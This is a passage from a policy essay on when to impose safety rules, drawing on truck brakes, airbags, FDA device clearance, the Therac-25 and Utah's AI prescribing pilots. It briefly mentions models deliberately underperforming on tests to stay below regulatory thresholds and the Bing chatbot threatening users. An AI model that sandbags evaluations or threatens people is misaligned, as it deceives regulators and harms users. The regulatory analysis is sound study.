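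That overstates the delay. If sales collapsed as soon as the requirement ended, truck owners had mostly been buying antilock because they had to, and few would have bought it in the 1970s without a rule. Western Europe is a better comparison, and antilock spread slowly there too. NHTSA estimated that only 4.5% of trucks and tractors there had it in 1987. European countries began requiring it on new models of the heaviest vehicles in October 1991, five or six years before the United States. The failed rule may explain some of that gap.

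It's also possible that the early rule hastened a working product, since several years of mass production exposed faults such as radio interference. By 1987 fleets in Europe and Australia reported no such interference. But NHTSA's account doesn't show whether European engineers learned from the American failures or just had better electronics. Most likely, the rule brought forward a bad first generation and modestly delayed the adoption of a good one.

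NHTSA prepared the second requirement very differently. It put 200 antilock-equipped tractors into ordinary fleets for two years, and 19 antilock components failed, so at most about one tractor in ten had a failure. The new rule required a warning lamp in the cab and, on trailers built in the first eight years, a second lamp that the driver of an older tractor could see in the mirror. It didn't require the aggressive brakes that had made failures so dangerous.

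The second rule was more prescriptive than the first in one respect, because it explicitly required antilock systems. NHTSA explained that a pure outcome standard would have needed tests at many speeds, loads and road surfaces, which manufacturers couldn't practically run. NHTSA defined antilock broadly, as any system that senses how the wheels are turning and adjusts the brakes in response. Makers of non-electronic alternatives still objected that the rule excluded their products.

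The benefits of antilock brakes turned out to be fairly small. *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) estimated that antilock on the tractor reduced all reported crashes by 3%. The estimated 2% reduction in fatal crashes wasn't statistically significant. Jackknifing fell sharply, but in fatal crashes tractors with antilock ran into the vehicle ahead more often. The true benefit may be larger, since some older tractors already had antilock and some newer ones had broken systems. If these estimates are roughly right, though, the years of delay caused fewer deaths than supporters of antilock would have feared.

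NHTSA rejected a 2010 petition that cited the study and asked the agency to scrap or weaken the requirement. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking notes that antilock braking has since become the basis for electronic stability control, a benefit that a study of antilock braking alone would miss.

### Airbags and the unbelted dummy

In 1984, when many Americans didn't wear seat belts, NHTSA amended another standard, FMVSS 208, to require new cars to protect people in the front seats without any action on their part. The requirement took effect in stages from the late 1980s, and manufacturers could meet it with airbags or with belts that fastened automatically.

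The rule left carmakers free to choose the size and timing of an airbag. They had to crash the car into a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour and keep the forces on a dummy's head and chest below set limits. The dummy was the size of an average man, and the car had to pass both with it belted and with it unbelted.

An unbelted dummy keeps moving forward as the car stops, so the airbag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second and be firm enough to catch a grown man. That encouraged manufacturers to fit forceful airbags, which can kill a child who is close to the dashboard when they inflate. Most of the children who died were babies in rear-facing seats or unbelted older children who had slid forward when the driver braked, and they died in fairly slow crashes.

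NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) gives the following totals up to 15 February 1997. The last column shows one total divided by the other.

| | Lives saved by airbags | People killed by airbags | Lives saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,639 | 21 | 78 |
| Front passengers | 189 | 40, including 38 children | 5 |
| Total | 1,828 | 61 | 30 |

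NHTSA's count of adult deaths was incomplete, so the ratio of lives saved to deaths may have been lower for drivers. Even so, airbags had clearly saved far more people than they had killed. The ratio was much worse on the passenger side than overall, and almost all the passengers killed were children.

The rule only partly targeted the wrong failure. NHTSA expected more than two-thirds of the people airbags would save to be unbelted, so testing with an unbelted dummy addressed a real danger. The mistake was leaving out everyone much smaller than the dummy or much closer to the airbag. A child-sized dummy placed against the dashboard could have revealed the problem before the cars went on sale, so children needed a better test more than a delayed rule.

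On 6 January 1997, NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers make airbags less powerful, by 20 to 35% on average, and the correction took effect quickly, on 19 March. Manufacturers could temporarily replace the unbelted barrier crash with a gentler sled test that simulated a standard crash. The Center for Auto Safety and a group of parents objected that the new test was too lenient and that more adults would die. For that reason, NHTSA regarded the change as a stopgap. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) brought back the barrier crash for unbelted dummies and added tests to protect small women and young children.

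NHTSA could act because its crash investigators had been identifying airbag deaths one by one, and it knew of 22 children killed in 1996 alone. It had no comparable count of antilock failures in 1975.

The standard doesn't deserve credit for every life saved. By the early 1990s customers wanted airbags, and in 1991 Congress required them in all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade. Raising belt use was also a cheaper way to save lives. NHTSA calculated that an increase from 68% to 80% would save 2,900 more people a year, nearly as many as it expected airbags in every vehicle to save. But states controlled belt laws, and NHTSA had to write a rule that accounted for drivers who didn't wear belts.

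### Early rules for AI

Writers who urge caution about AI rules fear the same mistakes. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages without mentioning large language models. Early American state laws covered topics such as using AI to assess video interviews. By 2024 the main public concern was a kind of AI that none of these rules was written for.

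This shows that lawmakers are poor at predicting technology, but missing a danger is different from imposing a harmful constraint. A law on AI in job interviews is no worse for omitting chatbots. It becomes a premature constraint only if it blocks better interview software or makes people think that lawmakers have dealt with AI.

*A Moving Target* (Leicht, 2025) gives a stronger example. The EU added rules for general-purpose models that depended partly on how much computing power a developer had used in training. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which made the amount used in training a worse guide to what the model can do. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have had the same problem. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) adds that a threshold meant for a few giant models will eventually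 cover many ordinary ones.

Leicht's criticism also applies to scaling requirements. A law that takes effect when AI reaches a certain level needs a measure of that level. If the measure is vague, nobody knows when the law applies. If it is precise, developers may train their models to stay below the level or have them deliberately do badly on the test. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. A regulator who sets a bad trigger today has made an early mistake, even if the duties come later.

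The best-known example of a frozen design is the nuclear reactor. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of types. Bryan and Teodoridis write that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and that light-water reactors came to dominate although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. The US Navy also contributed to that dominance. It had already chosen light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave the design a head start before the licensing rules could favour it.

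Dickinson and Frazier worry most about how long bad laws last. California required furniture foam to resist an open flame, and manufacturers across the country met the rule by adding chemicals that may be toxic. This was another outcome standard with a side effect that nobody measured. Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply general principles such as reasonable care to each new case.

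Courts learn from real failures, but they depend on injured people who can prove what went wrong and on contracts that leave those people something to claim. The subpostmasters lacked proof, and Timberline's licence left its customer little to claim. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI agent could also lack proof unless a rule had already required the hospital to keep records.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that early railway authorities worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour but neglected exploding boilers. They don't conclude that regulators should wait, because doing nothing also shapes a technology. Lawmakers can change a rule when they know more, as the EU has done by delaying parts of the AI Act. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that governments struggle to reopen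 a hard-won compromise.

### How much evidence should come first?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that AI policies that require a heavy commitment should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers often advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could lose the firm a lawsuit. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years calling for more research before governments acted.

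Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may do, but argue that it is a reason to introduce some requirements sooner. These include registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and allowing independent assessments, all of which produce evidence.

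The air brake case supports them. Nobody knew how often antilock systems failed until fleets checked, and NHTSA could have required regular checks from the first day. Their argument also suggests setting a reliability requirement in stages. A regulator could fix the measure and the method of proof early, so that every hospital counts its agent's errors the same way, and add the threshold and penalty once the counts are available.

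Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden, though. They reasonably call the burden of registering a model negligible, but independent assessments can be slow and expensive. Dickinson and Frazier cite US environmental impact statements, which cost $250,000 to $2 million on average even though the government has little information on whether they are worth it. Reports are also useful as evidence only if someone competent reads them. Casper and colleagues expect any slide from reporting duties to stricter limits to depend on what the reports reveal, which assumes that lawmakers respond more to evidence than to news coverage.

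Bommasani has since set out a broader position with two Princeton researchers who are sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI company leaders, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the power seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from AI take only the obstacles seriously. The neglected quadrant contains those who take both seriously.

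Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, so they want to reform institutions rather than bypass or freeze them. If AI finds promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to speed up trials while preserving their purpose. They also want society to be better able to withstand failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

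They don't say when to set reliability requirements, but their view bears on the question. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, regulators have more time to learn, which favours scaling the requirements with deployment. Resilience, however, has to exist before a failure, because a hospital can't train pharmacists to check orders by hand on the day its agent breaks down. The main doubt is about speed, since hospitals may take years to reorganise, but a flawed update can reach all of them overnight.

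### Making an early rule safer to get wrong

FMVSS 121 and the airbag rule both regulated goals instead of methods, as critics of early rules often recommend, and both went wrong. Truck makers could choose any design, but only antilock brakes could meet the limits. Airbag makers optimised for a man-sized dummy. A goal-based rule keeps options open only if more than one design can pass and the test includes the people most at risk. For example, a limit on the hospital agent's dangerous errors should apply separately to orders for children, or the agent could pass because of its record with adults. Regulating goals did make the airbag rule easy to repair, since NHTSA could change one test without redesigning anyone's product.

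Review dates work best when they depend on evidence. NHTSA postponed the air brake standard several times, but each time it set a new date and hoped the equipment would be ready. Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunrise clause, under which a law takes effect only when stated conditions exist, such as a regulator able to test for compliance. In 1975, a trial with 200 trucks would have been a good condition. They also recommend sunset clauses, which end a law unless lawmakers renew it. Sunset clauses suit a rule that might block better designs, but they are riskier for one that prevents deaths, because a busy or divided legislature could let such a rule lapse by accident.

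Waivers let a regulator correct part of a rule while keeping the rest. NHTSA suspended the air brake standard for buses for a year after their antilock systems behaved erratically. It also allowed off switches for passenger airbags in vehicles whose back seats couldn't fit a baby seat. Each exception covered a defined group for a limited time. NASA's waiver for its booster joint shows the danger of letting managers who need to meet a schedule excuse themselves from a rule, so someone else should decide whether to grant waivers. Companies that write their own safety commitments can also excuse themselves from them, and Anthropic has already revised some of its own.

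Applying a requirement narrowly at first limits the damage if it turns out to be a mistake. NHTSA phased in its second antilock requirement, covering tractors in 1997, air-braked trailers and other air-braked trucks in 1998, and vehicles with hydraulic brakes in 1999. A fault in the tractor systems would have shown up before the rule applied to the other vehicles. A regulator of medical AI could similarly start with agents that enter chemotherapy orders without review, rather than all AI in hospitals. Patients on other drugs would go without protection in the meantime.

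The air brake standard also shows that a safeguard can make things worse when it fails. The new trucks had stronger brakes because designers were counting on antilock, so a truck with broken antilock could be more dangerous than an old one. A rule requiring a second AI model to check the hospital agent's orders could have the same effect if hospitals then cut the pharmacists who used to check them. The regulator could avoid this by requiring hospitals to keep those pharmacists until the second model has proved reliable on real orders.

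## Requirements that follow the class of risk: medical devices

NHTSA wrote one braking standard for almost every new vehicle with air brakes. Congress took a different approach to medical devices in 1976, when it told the FDA to sort them by risk and demand the most evidence for the most dangerous ones. The FDA still uses this system and applies the same classes to medical software.

### Three classes and a shortcut

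Before 1976, companies could generally sell a new medical device in the United States without showing it to the FDA first. The Medical Device Amendments ended that, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, injured thousands of women. As the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains, the law created three classes based on how risky a type of device is and how well controls after sale can manage the risk.

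- **Class I** covers simple products such as bandages. Manufacturers must register, label their products honestly and follow good manufacturing practice.
- **Class II** covers moderate risks, such as infusion pumps. Congress wanted the FDA to write a performance standard for each type, but the agency wrote almost none. In 1990 Congress let it use other "special controls" instead, such as guidelines and patient registries.
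- **Class III** covers products such as heart valves. The manufacturer needs premarket approval, which means convincing the FDA that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Most Class II devices reach the market by another route, named after section 510(k) of the underlying statute. The manufacturer notifies the FDA and argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it works differently, it must also raise no new kinds of safety question and come with data showing that it is as safe and effective. In a 1996 case about a pacemaker, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

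According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress meant the 510(k) route as a short-term measure while the FDA did the enormous job of classifying every device on the market.

### Grandfathered devices as the yardstick

Devices already on sale in May 1976 could stay on the market. 510(k) extended this grandfathering to new devices, which could be cleared by matching an old one that nobody had ever assessed. The new device could then serve as the predicate for a third. Even some Class III types could be cleared this way until the FDA required full applications for them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA was still clearing some of them that way.

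When each new device is compared only with an earlier one, small declines in safety can accumulate. Suppose each model can cause 5% more injuries than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, because no affordable test could detect so small a difference. Even if every comparison is reasonable, the injury rate will be 63% higher after ten generations (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and about 2.7 times as high after twenty. Most devices probably improve from one model to the next, but the law requires only that they be no worse than something already sold.

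The best-known example is DePuy's ASR hip implant, which the FDA cleared through 510(k) without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back to designs from before 1976, including some that surgeons had already abandoned.

By then the FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) process. In July 2011 the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) lacked the legal basis to be a reliable screen for the safety and effectiveness of moderate-risk devices, and that no reform could make it one. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports that the committee recommended the FDA put its limited resources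 into a replacement that combined clearance before sale with better surveillance afterwards. This would have affected most of the industry's moderate-risk products. Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes that more than 80% of the devices cleared through 510(k) are Class II.

The committee said the 510(k) process could not establish whether devices were safe, but stressed that it was not calling those on the market unsafe. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency should keep 510(k) but was open to improving it. The FDA tightened parts of the process, and in 2016 it required premarket approval for hips like the ASR. But in 2018 it reported that nearly a fifth of clearances still relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

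The temporary shortcut has lasted 50 years. The FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year through it, and each clearance gives another manufacturer a predicate to build on. A regulator who allows early AI agents to set the standard for later ones should expect that standard to last too. Comparing each new agent with a fixed error limit, or with the best agent on the market, would be safer than comparing it with any agent a hospital has already installed.

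### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients, and at least three of them died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it struck the patient directly. AECL's earlier models had electrical and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented this. On the Therac-25, AECL removed most of them and relied on software instead, part of which it had adapted from the earlier models.

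*The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out software errors, although the Therac-25 relied almost entirely on software for safety. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification. AECL then brought the machine to the US market through the 510(k) process by claiming it was equivalent to its older machines. The Therac-25 had the same purpose and, on paper, a similar design, but it lacked the parts that had made the older machines safe.

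In Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator mistakenly typed "x" for X-rays and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator finished editing within that time, the software did not register the change. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Such messages were common and usually harmless, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. He had absorbed perhaps a hundred times the intended dose. Slow, careful testing would never have triggered the fault. The same fault was later found in the software of the older Therac-20, where the interlocks had prevented overdoses and hospitals had noticed only blown fuses.

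The sixth overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A counter in the program rolled over to zero once every 256 passes, and on that pass the software skipped a check of the turntable's position. AECL had by then spent months repairing the Tyler fault. In the meantime, it had told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA had declared the machine defective in May 1986 but was still negotiating the repairs when the Yakima patient was hurt eight months later.

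Hardware finally protected patients. In February 1987 AECL announced changes that included a circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner explain that the circuit worked independently of the software, so it guarded against many undiscovered faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of "guard" for AI.

The Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, so a hospital that counted only its own clean treatments could have judged it very reliable. The machine might also have met a limit on the software's failure rate. A rule that no single software error may release the full beam would have stopped the machine at the design stage, and regulators could have written that rule without failure data. Aviation's software standard, DO-178, came out in 1982, the same year AECL started selling the machine,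 so the idea of special rules for dangerous software already existed.

Leveson and Turner caution against applying the lesson of the Therac-25 too literally. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the software's requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors. Better programming alone would therefore not prevent most of these accidents. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson also warns that software now often controls the hardware backups that remain.

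### Rules for software and for changing it

After the accidents, rules for device software arrived slowly. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, a duty that had fallen mainly on manufacturers. From 1997 the FDA required manufacturers of most higher-risk devices, and of any device automated with software, to follow a documented design process. In 2002 it published *General Principles of Software Validation*, which explains how to show that software does what its users need. These are process standards, and the FDA never set a maximum failure rate for medical software.

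According to its 2002 guidance, the FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing the software after its first release. The agency therefore tells manufacturers to analyse how a change affects the whole program, not just the part they changed.

Original releases caused 50 of the recalls, and later changes caused 192, almost four times as many. But manufacturers release a program once and may update it many times, and the FDA did not count the updates, so the 79% does not show how risky each update was. If a typical program had more than four updates, each one was less likely to cause a recall than the original release. Approval before sale still missed most of the faults that led to recalls, because most were introduced after the FDA's review.

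The rules have changed more slowly than the software. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA has based its requirements for manufacturers' quality systems largely on an international standard, ISO 13485, but it describes the new requirements as substantially similar to the old ones. Its newer guidance on software used in production replaces only one section of the 2002 document. A process standard can evidently stay in use through several generations of technology, but it is harder to say whether this reflects good design or inertia, as it was with DO-178.

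### What testing before sale is worth

Economists have used the device system to estimate the delay and lost revenue that early requirements cause. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first product of each new type with the first rival to follow it, using approvals of high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007. The pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for its follower. In an early version of the paper, Stern estimated that such a delay could cost a company about 8% of the revenue it expected over the product's lifetime.

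Stern found that approval times had little to do with technical novelty and more to do with uncertainty about what the FDA wanted to see. She looked at nine devices for which the agency had published formal guidelines. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after publication, according to the Smith School of Business. The sample is small, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because the FDA may have published guidelines when it already understood a device well.

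Stern's result still weakens the assumption that early rules always slow companies down, because a pioneer already faces a requirement but doesn't know what it is. For the hospital agent, a regulator could save developers months by publishing the definition of a serious error and the accepted test, even if it set the threshold later. Small companies would probably gain most, since Stern found they were less likely to be pioneers.

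Approval can also help a good product, because doctors hesitate to use something untested. Grennan and Town (2020) studied the trade-off between more testing and earlier access for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. European rules required less testing, so new stents usually went on sale there first. European doctors then learned about them through use, while American doctors had trial results from the start. Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate how patients and manufacturers would fare under shorter or longer trials. They found that US requirements came close to the best balance and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale.

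Suppose a new stent will be on the market for five years, and each year it is worth either 10 more than the old stent or 10 less. Doctors can't tell which without evidence. A one-year trial before sale would settle the question. Without the trial, doctors find out after two years of use. If the odds are even, running the trial is worth 4 × 5 = 20 on average, because doctors use the stent for the last four years only if it is better. Skipping the trial is worth 3 × 5 = 15, because the first two years break even on average. If the stent instead has an 80% chance of being better, it is worth an average of 6 a year before doctors know and 8 a year afterwards, when they use it only if it is better. Skipping the trial is then worth 2 × 6 + 3 × 8 = 36, and running it is worth 4 × 8 = 32. A trial can therefore be worth the delay for an unfamiliar product but not for one that experts already have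 good reason to trust.

The comparison depends on doctors learning from use within two years. With stents they often could, since cardiologists follow their patients and publish what they find. Where nobody counts errors, people learn much less from use, and the case for testing before deployment is stronger.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with types whose class stayed the same. In the reclassified types, new products became more numerous and better, especially from small firms and firms with little regulatory experience. More companies entered, and prices fell for the procedures that used the devices.

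Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries, and for some types of device they fell. He suggests that lawsuits explain the fall. Premarket approval shields a manufacturer from many claims in state courts, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. The Supreme Court confirmed this protection for premarket approval in 2008. A company whose product moves down from Class III therefore faces less FDA scrutiny but is more exposed to lawsuits from injured patients. This gives some support to Gans's model of AI regulation, in which liability can work better than early restrictions, though a device that fails leaves more evidence than an AI system that gives bad advice.

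The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, published a brief on Rogers's research claiming that the benefits forgone could reach $55 billion a year if the same relationship held for all 2,500 current Class II types. That extrapolation is doubtful because the FDA chose which types to move, and presumably chose those it understood best and worried about least. Rogers's evidence supports relaxing rules for familiar devices, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the FDA had never been strict with them.

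Requirements can loosen as evidence accumulates, although both supporters and critics of scaling tend to imagine them only getting stricter. The FDA has often placed a new type of device in the highest class and moved it down once there was evidence. The same could work for the hospital agent. It would start under the strictest rules for unsupervised work, and the regulator would loosen them for common drugs after some years of clean records. This would give the developer a reason to collect those records.

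### Approving updates in advance

By mid-2025 the FDA had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, the great majority of them cleared through the 510(k) pathway. A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device that rarely changes, such as a pump, better than an AI model whose developer wants to retrain it every few months.

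In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device and, once the plan is approved, can make the changes it covers without applying again. Under FDA guidance issued two years later, a plan for AI software has three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

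Suppose the hospital agent's supplier wants to retrain it twice a year on recent orders. The plan could require each new version to process 30,000 stored orders without a serious error. By the rule of three, that result would support a limit of one serious error in 10,000 orders. If a version fails, the supplier can't release it. The plan sets the measure, threshold, proof and consequence before the supplier builds the new version.

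Repeated attempts create a loophole, though. A version whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so a supplier that tries 20 such versions, each on fresh orders, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same 30,000 orders could be worse, because the supplier would gradually fit the agent to the test. A good plan should therefore cap the number of attempts, require fresh orders for each one, and have someone outside the company hold the answers.

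When a new device's predicate has been changed under the plan, Congress requires the FDA to compare the new device with the version of the predicate that the agency originally reviewed. This prevents a series of small, unreviewed changes from lowering the standard for later devices.

A change control plan would be much less useful if the supplier wanted to replace the agent's underlying model with a new one. The manufacturer has to describe its changes in advance, and nobody can describe how an unreleased model will differ from the current one. The plans work for expected improvements, but the biggest advances in AI have come from new models.

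These requirements apply only to software that the FDA treats as a device. The agency has reduced its oversight of some tools that advise doctors, as its 2026 guidance on decision support shows. It has also stayed out of the first American experiments with AI that prescribes. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), by the Associated Press, reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, where state officials waived the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals.

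### Utah's prescribing pilots

Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, describes states moving quickly to set up regulatory sandboxes while federal regulation stalls. In a sandbox, the state suspends certain rules for one company, for a limited time, and watches what happens. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work. Sandboxes are meant to supply that evidence.

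In January 2026, Utah began a programme with Doctronic, a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers would sample about 10%. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and its members asked the state to halt the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the AI had to pass complicated cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists could always ask for one.

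After about three months, physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

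In October the state added three more pilots, as *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), from ASCO AI in Oncology, reports. One of them, run by the company Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

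1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently check and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or one that the AI has passed on.

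To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is a scaling requirement with thresholds fixed in advance, much like the speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

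The rule of three gives the most that each of these counts could show, if every case were free of serious errors.

| Source of evidence | Cases | Limit supported with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, stage one | 100 | 1 in 33 | 90% |
| Doctronic, one class of drug | 250 | 1 in 83 | 78% |
| Nolla, stage two | 500 | 1 in 167 | 61% |
| Nolla, earlier tests | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | almost zero |

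The first 100 patients can reveal an AI that goes badly wrong in one case in ten, but they are too few to distinguish an excellent AI from one that seriously harms one patient in a thousand. The absence of adverse events in stage one is even weaker evidence about the AI alone, because two physicians stand between it and the patient, so the result mostly shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together. The 10,000 earlier cases could show much more, but only if reviewers could recognise every serious error and the cases resembled those of real patients using their own phones.

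Agreement with physicians is easier to measure because disagreements are common. If the state applies the 95% target to the first 100 patients, an AI whose true agreement rate is 90% has about a 6% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 95% has a 62% chance. The test would therefore usually catch a clearly inferior AI but often fail a borderline one. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may simply go along with it, so it would be better to have them prescribe before seeing it, at least for some patients. With two physicians on every case, Nolla could then measure how often they disagree with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether 95% is demanding.

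Evidence builds up much more slowly in stage three. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error in 1,000 that causes no obvious side effect at first. A 10% sample would take ten months on average to include one, by which time about ten patients would have received a bad prescription. To support a limit of one serious error in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean cases, which would take 25 years at 100 a month. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in staged pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

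This may be acceptable for acne. The AI can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, so a typical mistake does little damage, and the physicians still look at every reported side effect. The choice of drugs protects patients far more than the counts do. The danger is that someone will treat 600 uneventful acne cases as a reason to let an AI prescribe something riskier. Nolla's adviser already hopes to include patients as young as 13 and mentions urinary infections and influenza as possible next steps, but each of these extensions would need its own count.

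Utah has handled liability better than the early software industry did. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), between the Utah office and the two companies behind Nolla, prohibits using terms of service to limit company liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The agreement lasts twelve months, covers only the services in Nolla's proposal, and is explicitly not a state endorsement of the technology.

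On 24 November 2026 the office and a state legislator posted a draft law for clinical AI. Nolla's pilot had been running for seven weeks and could not yet have finished its second stage, so any evidence the drafters used came mostly from elsewhere. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system. An assistive system drafts notes or suggests diagnoses but does nothing clinical until a licensed professional decides. A directive system can act before the professional's review if it follows a protocol approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system handles diagnosis, treatment or prescribing without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a professional evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. The weekly checks in Nolla's second stage would not meet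 that definition.

The draft thus classifies AI by its independence, whereas Congress in 1976 classified devices mainly by the harm they could do. Both approaches are incomplete. Independence, for example, doesn't distinguish an AI that prescribes acne cream on its own from one that prescribes blood thinners on its own, but a regulator should want far more than 600 patients' worth of evidence about the second.

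## Requirements measured against human drivers: automated driving

Rules for automated cars, like Utah's draft law, sort systems by how independently they act. Engineers use a scale from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather.

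Car regulators also have a long record of how often people fail at the same task, which regulators of prescribing AI mostly lack. Police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so a regulator can require automated cars to have no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads. That threshold needs no new definition of failure and starts from a level of risk that society already lives with.

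The regulator still has to choose which humans to use. Suppose drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful drivers, who crash once per million miles. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. An automated car that is 20% safer than average has 1.16, so it is worse than a careful driver. (These figures are invented.)

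### A detailed rule before the cars

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157 on 24 June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). In countries that apply it, a government authority has to approve each model before anyone can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers only keeping a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorway traffic jams.

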